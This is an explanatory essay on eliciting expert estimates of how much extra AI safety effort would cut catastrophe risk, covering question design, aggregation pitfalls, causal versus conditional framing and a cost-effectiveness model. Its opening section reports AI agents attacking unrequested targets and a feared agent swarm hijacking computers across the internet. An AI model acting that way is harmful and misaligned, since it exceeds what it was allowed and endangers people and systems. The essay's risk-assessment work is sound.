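# Expert elicitation of how much additional preparation would reduce the risk of AI catastrophe

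## Why experts are asked what more preparation would achieve

Expert elicitation uses a set procedure to obtain probabilities or ranges from experts where data are lacking. Nuclear regulators have used it to estimate the risk of reactor accidents, and climate scientists to estimate how far the sea may rise. It could also help people decide how much effort to put into making AI safer. That decision depends on how far additional preparation would lower the probability of an AI catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Additional preparation means safety effort beyond what would happen anyway, whether in money, researchers, safeguards or time.

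In the autumn of 2026, the preparation under debate was extra time. In September Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He did so because AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building their successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He believed that "even an extra year or two", if developers spent it on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. The Indian Express (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him.

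Amodei attached no number to "greatly". Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% would justify a very expensive slowdown, but cutting it only to 19.9% might not, though with stakes this high some people would defend that too. The value of a year of delay also depends on when it comes. Amodei thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study.

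At the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, set by "grim cosmic dice", and wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei had proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Lifland and his colleagues estimate from their modelling that this would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, both with wide uncertainty. These estimates don't cover how much risk the extra time would remove, which is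 what Amodei and Lifland disagree about.

### No frequency to look up

Most risk figures in daily life come from counting. An insurer estimates the chance that a house burns down by dividing last year's fires by the number of houses. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, call this the frequentist notion of probability, which requires a record of past events.

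There are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find "no historical precedents or even close analogies" either. We can also infer very little from the absence of a catastrophe so far. Even if the risk were 60% a year, three years would pass without one about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and the AI systems of the first year would be a poor guide to those of the third.

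Risk analysts can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event by splitting it into steps that have each happened before, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying. They can also study near misses. But such calculations require a good deal of judgement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza starts a pandemic. Both teams used the same simple model, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

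With AI, even listing the steps is hard. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail. Nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI working in open-ended settings. Tests of AI models are of limited help because most measure performance under controlled and simplified conditions, whereas a risk model has to account for how attackers adapt and people respond.

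Even a long record would not settle how much additional preparation would reduce the risk, because that depends on how the outcome with the preparation differs from the outcome without it. A drug trial measures this kind of difference by giving the drug to some patients and withholding it from others. Researchers can't run a similar trial on slowing AI down, because they have only one world and no second one to compare it with.

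The single outcome we observe is weak evidence of how much a slowdown reduced the risk. One expert might think a slowdown would lower the risk from 20% to 15%, while another thinks it would leave the risk at 20%. If the slowdown goes ahead and no catastrophe follows, the first expert gave that outcome a probability of 85% and the second gave it 80%. The outcome therefore favours the first expert's view by a ratio of 17 to 16, which should change almost nobody's mind.

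The baseline risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe without the additional preparation, is also hard to hold constant. Beard and colleagues observe that people who take a threat more seriously may work harder to reduce it, so assessing a risk can change it. They generally interpret published estimates as the risk if people keep mitigating it about as much as they did when the estimate was made.

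So analysts turn to judgement. Of the sources in Beard and colleagues' review, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source that dealt with AI. Jackson and colleagues see the growing use of elicitation in AI risk work as partly making up for poor evaluations, and they warn that experts struggle to give informed answers without prior data. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert opinion may be the best evidence available but argues that policymakers need not ask for it as probabilities.

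Lohn has a point when the decision is a choice among safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different figures for expected damage and still rank safeguards in the same order. Sometimes a ranking is all a decision-maker needs. A slowdown is a harder case because it requires sacrifices, and whoever makes them will want to know how much risk it removes.

### What experts state, and how analysts combine it

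An expert who answers such a question gives a *subjective probability*, which measures how strongly they believe that something will happen. For example, an expert might say, "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10%." Such a figure need not be arbitrary, because the expert can give reasons for it, others can dispute those reasons, and the expert should revise it when new evidence appears.

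A single figure for a quantity such as the risk reduction from a two-year slowdown does not show how uncertain the expert is. Analysts therefore tend to ask for several *quantiles*, which together give a rough picture of the expert's whole probability distribution. A quantile is a value that the expert thinks the truth will fall below with a stated probability. Suppose an expert gives a reduction of 0 percentage points as the 5% quantile, 3 points as the 50% quantile (the median) and 12 points as the 95% quantile. This expert thinks there is a 50% chance that the slowdown lowers the risk by less than 3 points, a 5% chance that it lowers the risk by more than 12, and a 5% chance that it raises the risk.

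*Calibration* is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. When an expert gives 5% and 95% quantiles for many quantities, the true value should fall between them about nine times in ten. If it does so only five times in ten, the expert's ranges are too narrow, which is called *overconfidence* here.

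Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a few hours of basic training will make most people reliable judges of their own uncertainty. They complain that few people who publish figures on existential risk (threats of human extinction or civilisational collapse) report any such training. Forecasters also improve by learning how their earlier forecasts turned out, but *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback". Forecasts of a slowdown's effect are even harder to check, because nobody will ever observe the world in which the slowdown did not happen.

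Experts disagree, so their answers have to be combined into one. The experts can do this themselves by reaching agreement. For example, three experts whose medians are 2, 3 and 13 points might meet, argue over their reasons and settle on a shared median of 4. Alternatively, the analyst can apply a formula to the three original answers. Their average is 6 and their median is 3, so using the average instead of the median doubles the result. The *Delphi method* combines elements of both approaches. Experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise over several rounds, after which the analyst usually computes a summary of the final answers.

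Formulas can also mislead when a question has parts, a problem that Beard and colleagues raise about surveys on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Take three experts:

| | Chance that superintelligence arrives | Chance of extinction if it does | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Expert B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Expert C | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The median of the last column is 9%. An analyst who instead multiplies the medians of the first two columns gets 25% from the same answers. Any study that breaks the effect of preparation into steps has to decide whether to combine the experts' answers before or after multiplying.

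### What "AI catastrophe" has meant

Published figures for AI catastrophe are based on different definitions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. Forecasters have also used a much higher threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Growiec and Prettner define "AI doom" as human extinction or permanent human disempowerment.

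Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe under Saeri and colleagues' financial criterion, even if nobody died, but not under Growiec and Prettner's definition. Saeri and colleagues' own criteria may also differ in severity. They place authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths but acknowledge that it might be closer in gravity to a hundred million.

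The periods differ as well. Saeri and colleagues quote a forecasting tournament in which participants put human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, while their own panel gave most of the risks it considered at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. These figures do not show which group was more worried. The panel was asked about a milder event, which raises the probability, over a shorter period, which lowers it, and there is no agreed way to convert one figure into the other. The individual estimates that Growiec and Prettner take from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI run from below 0.01% to above 95%. Some of that spread is surely real disagreement, but some may come from people answering different questions.

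Even a well-defined figure for doom would leave the question about preparation open. In Growiec and Prettner's model the probability of doom comes to

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[\, p_3 + (1 - p_3)\, p_4 \,\right]$$

where $p_1$ is the chance that AI arrives which can do every economically valuable task better than people, $p_2$ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions, $p_3$ the chance that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing from the start, and $p_4$ the chance that an AI with good goals at first cannot be corrected when they later go wrong. Among their illustrative scenarios, one sets all four at 0.5, which gives a risk of 18.8%. Another uses 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, which gives 19.5%.

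Now suppose that extra alignment research halves $p_3$ and does nothing else. The risk falls by about 3.1 points to 15.6% in the first scenario, and by about 2.3 points to 17.3% in the second. Two experts could therefore agree almost exactly on how dangerous AI is, while one expects the same research to reduce the risk by over a third more than the other does. Growiec and Prettner knew of no study that had elicited the four probabilities from experts, so their scenarios are guesses made to match figures that well-known people have given for the total.

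### Methods from other fields

*Structured expert judgement* is expert elicitation under a documented protocol that others can inspect and repeat. The decision analyst Simon French and his co-authors date the theory to at least the 1960s and the practical studies to the second half of the 1980s. They complain that people facing critical decisions still too often consult only one expert. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of human panels, lists nuclear regulation among the high-stakes fields where structured protocols are standard and cites recent elicitation studies on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

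Two of these protocols are the obvious candidates for asking about preparation. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator helps a group of experts agree on one probability distribution. In Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. Both methods come from statistics, nuclear safety and public health, where analysts often have at least some related data to check an expert's judgments against.

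A short search of the web and of preprints posted since June 2025 found no published study applying either protocol to the effect of additional preparation on AI risk, though it may have missed one. The closest match was a Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, in which panel members judged the same AI risks under business as usual and again with pragmatic mitigations in place.

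## Defining the risk reduction to be estimated

Suppose a funder wants to know what a research programme would do to the risk of AI catastrophe. Let $p_0$ be the baseline risk and $p_1$ the risk with the programme. The *absolute risk reduction* is the difference between them in percentage points. The *relative risk reduction*, $r$, is the share of the baseline risk that the programme removes:

$$\text{absolute reduction} = p_0 - p_1 \qquad\qquad r = 1 - \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

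A programme that lowers the risk from 20% to 15% achieves an absolute reduction of 5 points and a relative reduction of 25%. The absolute reduction equals the initial risk $p_0$ times the relative reduction $r$, so if an expert gives $p_0$ and either reduction, the other can be calculated.

Karger and colleagues recommend comparing policies by absolute reduction, because halving a threat of 1 in 1,000 removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, a hundred times as much as halving a threat of 1 in 100,000. (Their printed formula subtracts the probabilities in the opposite order from their definition in words, so it gives helpful policies a negative score.) The relative reduction is still useful when questioning experts, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can compare their views on what share of the danger a programme would remove.

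### Why averaging comes last

Consider two experts who assess the same programme:

| | Baseline risk | Relative reduction | Risk with the programme | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1 point |
| Expert B | 40% | 5% | 38% | 2 points |
| Mean | 21% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 1.5 points |

The mean absolute reduction is 1.5 points. Multiplying the mean baseline by the mean relative reduction instead gives about 5.8 points, far more than either expert believes. This shortcut overestimates the reduction here because the expert with the higher baseline expects the smaller relative reduction. That pattern is plausible for AI, since someone who thinks alignment is very hard may believe both that the risk is high and that a few more researchers would barely change it. With the opposite pattern, the shortcut would underestimate the reduction. The analyst should therefore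 compute each expert's absolute reduction before averaging.

Subtracting the mean of $p_1$ from the mean of $p_0$ also gives the mean reduction, but subtracting the medians may not give the median reduction. Suppose three experts think the programme would lower the risk from 10% to 9%, from 20% to 8%, and from 30% to 29%. Their median reduction is 1 percentage point. The median baseline is 20% and the median risk with the programme is 9%, so subtracting the medians gives 11 points.

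Real experts' baselines can differ by much more than this. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If the concerned group thought a programme would remove just 1% of the risk, that would be a reduction of 0.2 percentage points, which is more than the sceptics' estimate of the entire risk. An average of absolute reductions therefore mostly reflects the views of the most worried people. That is arithmetically correct if the analyst trusts both groups equally, but a decision-maker should also see each group's answer.

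### What the question has to specify

"How much would more safety research reduce the risk?" is too vague to use, because each expert will fill in the details differently. The analyst has to specify at least:

- The catastrophe, since a programme that makes cyberattacks less damaging may do little to prevent human extinction.
- The date by which it has to happen. A two-year slowdown could lower the risk by 2035 merely by moving a catastrophe from 2034 to 2036. Asking about a much later date as well shows whether the expert thinks the slowdown prevents the catastrophe or postpones it.
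- The baseline effort, meaning the research, regulation and safeguards that the expert should assume will exist anyway.
- The size and content of the extra effort. Twice the money won't buy twice the researchers if there are few to hire, and a new grant adds less than its face value if other funders withdraw in response.
- Who makes the effort. If one company pauses alone, its competitors can overtake it, which they could not do if every developer paused.

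A question that meets these requirements might read: "Suppose governments pay for enough extra technical alignment researchers to double the number who would otherwise be working in each year from January 2028 until 2035. What is the probability that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050?" The analyst would also ask for the same probability without the extra researchers and attach a description of that baseline.

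That description matters because people use different baselines. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about extinction or severe disempowerment from "unimpeded AI development". The median answer after the event was 70% among the 89 people whose two surveys they could match. The audience was not a random sample, but the word "unimpeded" would make the figure a poor baseline even if it were. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 70% if nobody restrains AI, 40% under the restraints they already expect, and 35% with an additional programme. The programme reduces the risk by 5 points, but an analyst who used the "unimpeded" figure as the baseline would estimate a reduction of 35.

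The Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if large language models reached several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* reports that the experts' forecasts fell back close to 0.3% when they assumed mitigations, including safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material. For someone deciding whether to adopt the mitigations once the models have those capabilities, the right starting point is 1.5%, from which the mitigations remove up to 1.2 percentage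 points, or about 80% of the risk. Starting from 0.3% would make them seem to achieve nothing.

### Raising effort and observing high effort

An expert can interpret "the risk if safety effort doubles" in two ways. The *causal* question is what would happen to the risk if someone doubled the effort. The *conditional* question is how likely catastrophe is in the futures where effort turns out to have doubled. Doubling the effort could lower the risk even if catastrophe is more likely in those futures, because people tend to work harder on safety when they have reason to be alarmed.

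Suppose that an alarming future and a calm one are equally likely:

| | Chance that effort is high | Risk with ordinary effort | Risk with high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming future | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Calm future | 20% | 5% | 4% |

High effort removes a fifth of the risk in each future. But if we learn only that effort is high, there is an 80% chance we are in the alarming future, and the risk is 0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%. If we learn that effort is ordinary, there is an 80% chance we are in the calm future, and the risk is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. An expert who answered the conditional question correctly would therefore report that the risk is twice as high when effort is high. The correct answer to the causal question is that high effort lowers the average risk from 17.5% to 14%.

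People have argued about this in connection with *futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies with the help of betting markets. In a conditional prediction market, traders bet on what will happen if a stated condition holds. As the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, someone who buys a contract for $0.12 gets that money back if the condition fails. If the condition holds, the contract pays $1 if the predicted event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who bets on catastrophe on the condition that effort doubles therefore needs to think only about the worlds in which effort doubles, including whatever made people double it.

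Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) that conditional prediction markets generally share the problems of observational studies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same point in 2015, using an imagined American election in which a society that follows the markets makes the wrong decision. Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a government drew lots to decide whether to double its safety budget, alarm could not affect the decision, so the conditional and causal answers would agree.

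I find Hanson's reply convincing for decisions that recur often enough for a government to randomise a few of them. I find it hard to imagine a government deciding on an international slowdown of AI by lottery. But a panel study doesn't need a real lottery, because the analyst can ask experts to suppose that one decided whether the slowdown happened. A market can't do this because it has to pay out on what really happens.

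Karger and colleagues solve the problem by rewording the question. They would ask forecasters what would happen if a policy took effect immediately, with all else constant. In their example, a steep carbon tax works but looks useless because politicians will adopt it only once Florida is under water. Forecasters who imagine the tax taking effect today can ignore when politicians would adopt it and consider only its effects.

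This wording needs two changes for AI. First, an analyst interested in a slowdown that starts in three years should replace "immediately" with that date, because the effect may differ greatly from that of a slowdown that starts now. Second, "all else constant" is ambiguous. If extra safety research led companies to take more risks, an expert might leave this response out by holding the companies' behaviour constant, but a decision-maker would want it included. The analyst should ask experts to hold constant everything before the programme starts, and to let everything afterwards respond to it.

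Conditional questions are useful for interpreting warning signs. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* concerns a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. Forecasters expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. The result would be evidence about how likely an outbreak is, even though the trial itself wouldn't cause one.

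### Doubling the effort

Proposals for extra effort come in many sizes, and a panel cannot assess them all. The analyst can instead ask one question: if total effort on AI safety were twice what it will otherwise be, what fraction of the risk would that avert? Call the answer $f$. The analyst then assumes *logarithmic returns*, meaning that every further doubling averts the same fraction again. Multiplying effort by $m$ amounts to $\log_2 m$ doublings, so

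$$r \approx f \log_2 m$$

A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so an answer of 3% per doubling implies a relative reduction of about 10%. By the same formula, a small programme that adds 1% to total effort would avert 3% × $\log_2 1.01$, or about 0.04% of the risk. For someone whose baseline risk is 20%, this is a little under 0.01 percentage points.

The approximation breaks down when $f$ or $m$ is large, because it subtracts a fraction of the original risk at every doubling. It is safer to let each doubling remove a fraction of the risk that remains:

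$$r = 1 - (1-f)^{\log_2 m}$$

| Increase in effort | $f$ = 3%, simple formula | $f$ = 3%, remaining risk | $f$ = 30%, simple formula | $f$ = 30%, remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3% | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 times | 10% | 9.6% | 99.7% | 69% |
| 100 times | 20% | 18% | 199% | 91% |

The choice of formula makes little difference for an expert who answers 3%. For an expert who answers 30%, the simple formula implies that a tenfold increase would remove almost all the risk and that a hundredfold increase would remove twice the total risk, which is impossible.

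The second formula still assumes that each doubling of effort brings equal returns, which may be wrong. The first few researchers might find the easy fixes, after which progress would be much harder. Or a line of research might achieve nothing until it has a large team and a powerful model to study. Both formulas also fail for large cuts in effort, since the predicted risk grows without limit as effort approaches zero. Timing matters too, because tenfold effort over twenty years is very different from tenfold effort next year, when most of the new researchers would still need training. A panel that cares about large increases should ask about a tenfold increase directly and use the formula only to check whether the two answers are consistent.

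Experts also need to agree on what they are doubling. If one expert counts only technical alignment research and another includes everything that AI companies spend on security, the second's doubling may cost many times more.

### Leaving room for harm

Safety work might raise the risk. A company might release a model with fewer precautions because it passed a safety test. Research that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, which can attract investment and speed up AI development. A slowdown that binds only careful developers could let careless ones take the lead.

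An expert who is asked what share of the risk a programme would remove, on a scale from 0% to 100%, cannot report a chance that the programme would increase the risk. Suppose the expert thinks the programme has a nine in ten chance of lowering the risk from 10% to 9%, and a one in ten chance of raising it to 15%. The expected risk with the programme is 9.6%, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. If the expert has to record the harmful case as no effect, the expected reduction becomes 0.9 points, more than twice as much.

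Relative reductions are awkward to average when preparation could increase the risk, because they can't rise above 100% but have no lower limit. A programme that raises the risk from 1% to 3% has a relative reduction of −200%. One expert with a low baseline who fears such an outcome could make the group's mean negative, even if the others expect reductions much larger than this increase of 2 percentage points.

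### Which numbers to ask for

The quickest approach is to ask for $r$ directly. It suits small programmes, because it is easier to say that a grant would remove 0.1% of the risk than to report a fall from 20% to 19.98%. But experts may answer without thinking about how the catastrophe would happen, and a funder can't work out from $r$ alone how much risk the programme removes in absolute terms.

The analyst can ask for $p_0$ and $p_1$ instead. Saeri and colleagues did roughly this when their panel judged risks under business as usual and with mitigations. An expert who thinks preparation would increase the risk can then give a $p_1$ higher than $p_0$. But a small difference between two rough estimates is very imprecise. If an expert rounds to whole percentage points and answers 20% and 19%, the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 2 points.

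A third approach is to split the risk into steps and ask how the programme would change each one. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe arrives, a 25% chance that it is misaligned if it arrives, and a 50% chance that people then fail to stop it. The baseline risk is 80% × 25% × 50% = 10%. If the programme lowers the second probability to 20% and the third to 40%, the risk falls to 6.4%. The steps show where the expert expects the benefit to come from, so a colleague who disagrees can say which number seems wrong.

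Experts have to estimate the later probabilities for only the cases that remain after the earlier steps, which is easy to get wrong. For example, the research might mainly fix misaligned systems that people would have caught anyway. The remaining misaligned systems would then be harder to stop, so the third probability might rise to 60%. The risk would be 80% × 20% × 60% = 9.6%, and the research would have almost no benefit.

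The number of steps can affect the result. If experts avoid answers close to 100%, each extra step lowers the product of their answers, and ten steps at 90% give 35%. Splitting a risk into alternative routes to catastrophe can have the opposite effect. Karger and colleagues warn that people may give a set of outcomes a lower probability than they give to its parts. For example, they may put the chance of a war in the next three years below the chances they gave for the individual years. Adding up the routes can then produce a higher total than asking about the catastrophe as a whole.

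More steps also require more questions. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes an attempt to obtain several thousand conditional probabilities from specialists in oesophageal cancer. The specialists struggled with mathematical notation and felt uneasy marking answers on a line labelled only with 0, 0.5 and 1. Many found it nearly impossible to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics, because the cancer is rare in the Netherlands. Questions based on lotteries took too long and involved situations that were hard to imagine.

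So the analyst should keep the number of steps small and choose them carefully. Karger and colleagues propose a score for choosing the events in a *conditional tree*, a diagram that branches according to whether each earlier event happens. They take the difference between the mean forecast of catastrophe if the event happens and the mean forecast if it doesn't, and divide it by the typical spread among forecasters within each branch. If the means are 20% and 5% and the standard deviation in each branch is 5 points, the score is about 3. An unrelated event, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series, would score close to zero. The Forecasting Research Institute experimented with such trees for AI risk between May 2022 and October 2023. The score picks out good warning signs because it measures a conditional relationship, but a study of preparation needs steps that the preparation would change.

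For most programmes I would ask for $p_0$ and $r$, show the expert the resulting $p_1$ and absolute reduction, and let the expert revise. I would add two or three steps when the experts disagree and the analyst wants to know why.

### Very small probabilities

The wording of a question can change the answer enormously. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its 2022 forecasting tournament, also covers a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. A follow-up survey of the same sample first gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then asked respondents to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused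 by AI.

The first median is 750,000 times the second. Because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, we can't tell how much each contributed. A percentage scale may draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, while a list that includes lightning deaths may draw them towards very small ones. I expect experts who already have a considered view would move much less than the public did, but the follow-up survey covered only the public. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among the institute's topics for future research.

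The wording matters to a funder because the baseline risk limits how much risk a programme can remove. If a programme averts a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI, the absolute reduction is 0.2 percentage points with the first wording and 1 in 300 million with the second. The relative reduction may depend less on the wording, but the funder still has to multiply it by a baseline to get the absolute reduction.

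*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends considering frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, but warns against comparing "1 in x" figures with different denominators. Readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. An expert who thinks a programme would lower the risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 700 could instead describe the change as from 200 in 100,000 to about 143 in 100,000. The analyst can also show the expert each answer as a percentage and as a frequency, and ask whether both look right.

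Experts should also allow for the possibility that their reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If $A$ means that the argument is sound, the probability of a catastrophe $X$ is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose an expert argues that the risk is 1 in 30 million. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% in that case, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the expert's estimate.

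The same reasoning limits how much risk an expert can claim a programme would remove. Someone who thinks a safeguard would cut the risk from 10% to 0.01% has to be at least 99.9% sure that it works, because a 0.1% chance that it does nothing would by itself leave a risk of 0.01%.

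## How such estimates have entered cost comparisons

A funder who knows how much risk a programme removes can divide that by the programme's cost and compare the result with other uses of the money. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) compared research on making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every human task at least as well as people) safe with preparation for feeding people after smoke from a nuclear war blocks the sun. That preparation would use *resilient foods*, such as mushrooms and seaweed, which need little or no sunlight. People who worked on existential risk already gave AI safety top priority, so there would be a strong argument for funding resilient foods if they achieved more per dollar.

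The paper measures both programmes by the expected share of humanity's long-term potential saved per dollar. It treats an AI catastrophe as the loss of all that potential, so the measure for AI safety is the absolute risk reduction per dollar.

### From a doubling of research to a dollar

The AI calculation begins with the baseline risk, which Denkenberger and colleagues estimated in two ways. The first takes a mean of 16% for all existential risk over the next hundred years and attributes 26% of it to AI, which gives about 4.2%. The second estimates the AI risk directly, with a mean of 8%. They gave the first method two thirds of the weight because it requires more thought, and the weighted average is about 5.5%.

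The remaining inputs turn this risk into a reduction per dollar:

| Input | 5% and 95% quantiles | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers by the time dangerous AI arrives | 90 to 1,000 | 500 |
| Extra share of bad scenarios averted if total safety work doubles | 0.1% to 10% | 3% |
| Researchers the field eventually gains for each one added now | 0.75 to 5 | 2.3 |
| Cost of a researcher's career | $3 million to $10 million | $6 million |

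If 500 extra researchers would avert 3% of the bad scenarios, they avert 0.006% each on average. With logarithmic returns, the first of them averts about 1.4 times the average, because the slope of $0.03 \log_2(n/500)$ at $n = 500$ researchers is $0.03/(500 \ln 2)$. Multiplying by 2.3 then accounts for the people who join because of the first recruit. The model leaves out the salaries of these additional people, which the authors admit may make AI safety look more cost-effective than it is.

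Multiplying all the means together gives

$$0.055 \times \frac{0.03}{500} \times 1.4 \times 2.3 \times \frac{1}{6{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$$

or about 2 in a trillion per dollar. At that rate, $100 million would lower the risk by a little under 0.02 percentage points. The paper's own range runs from $2 \times 10^{-14}$ to $1 \times 10^{-11}$ per dollar, so its top is 500 times its bottom.

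The product of the means only illustrates how the steps fit together. Denkenberger and colleagues ran a simulation that drew a value for every input 32,000 times and calculated the result each time. The average of those results can differ a lot from the product of the means, partly because the formula divides by two of the inputs. Suppose the field is equally likely to have 100 researchers or 900. The mean is 500, but the average of 1/100 and 1/900 is 1/180, so the average contribution per researcher is nearly three times what dividing by the mean would give. The average can also shift if inputs are correlated, as the risk and the size of the field might be.

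The effect of doubling all the safety work in the world has the widest range of the four inputs in the table. If the result is roughly lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), this input accounts for a little over half of the result's variance on a logarithmic scale. The input's mean of 3% is also a misleading summary. A lognormal distribution with its quantiles has a median of 1%, so doubling the work averts less than 1% of the bad scenarios in half of the simulated cases.

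This number came from a model, not an expert panel. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built the model, and the Oxford Prioritisation Project adapted it. Denkenberger and colleagues then updated parts of it, raising the estimates of AI risk and of the cost of a researcher. According to the forum thread *quant model for ai safety donations*, the Oxford project had estimated the cost of a researcher's career at $1.8 million, less than a third of the later figure. Denkenberger and colleagues did not test how sensitive their results were to the AI inputs, on the grounds that the Oxford project had already considered the uncertainties.

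The model does distinguish between marginal and average effects, which are easy to confuse. In the forum discussion *expected ethical value of a career in ai safety*, someone gave alignment researchers a 10% chance of averting disaster and divided it by the number of people in the field. A commenter objected that 500 people seemed to have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would have. The average therefore overstates what a new recruit would achieve.

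### A survey by the organisation being judged

For the food side, Denkenberger and colleagues did use a survey. It came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that works on resilient foods, and went to 32 researchers on global catastrophic risk, eight of whom replied. Two of the eight were co-authors of the paper, which reports that four responses came from ALLFED affiliates.

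In one question, respondents estimated the "additional percent mitigation" of the long-term harm from a full-scale nuclear war if about $100 million were spent on planning, research and development. Their mean estimate was 30%. On average, they also thought that such a war would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 42%, and that ALLFED's work had already mitigated 4% of the harm.

At least some of these were *own-programme estimates*, in which experts judge the effect of work that they do, lead or are paid for. The paper acknowledges that ALLFED members might overestimate the benefits of resilient foods and underestimate their own uncertainty, and that the wording assumed some benefit. The model separately deducted an average of 4% from the programme's effectiveness to account for the danger that a backup food supply would make governments less afraid of nuclear war.

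The comparison combined answers from people close to one programme with assumptions about the other taken from earlier work. A fairer study would have asked AI safety researchers what $100 million would achieve in their field. They might have been just as optimistic about their own work, but then both sides would at least have had similar biases.

### How much the result depends on the AI number

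The paper gives results for the survey answers and for a second set of food inputs chosen by one of the authors, Anders Sandberg. "Confidence" here means the share of simulated cases in which resilient foods do better:

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version: ratio of means | Survey version: confidence | Sandberg's version: ratio of means | Sandberg's version: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
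| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| Average over $100 million | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

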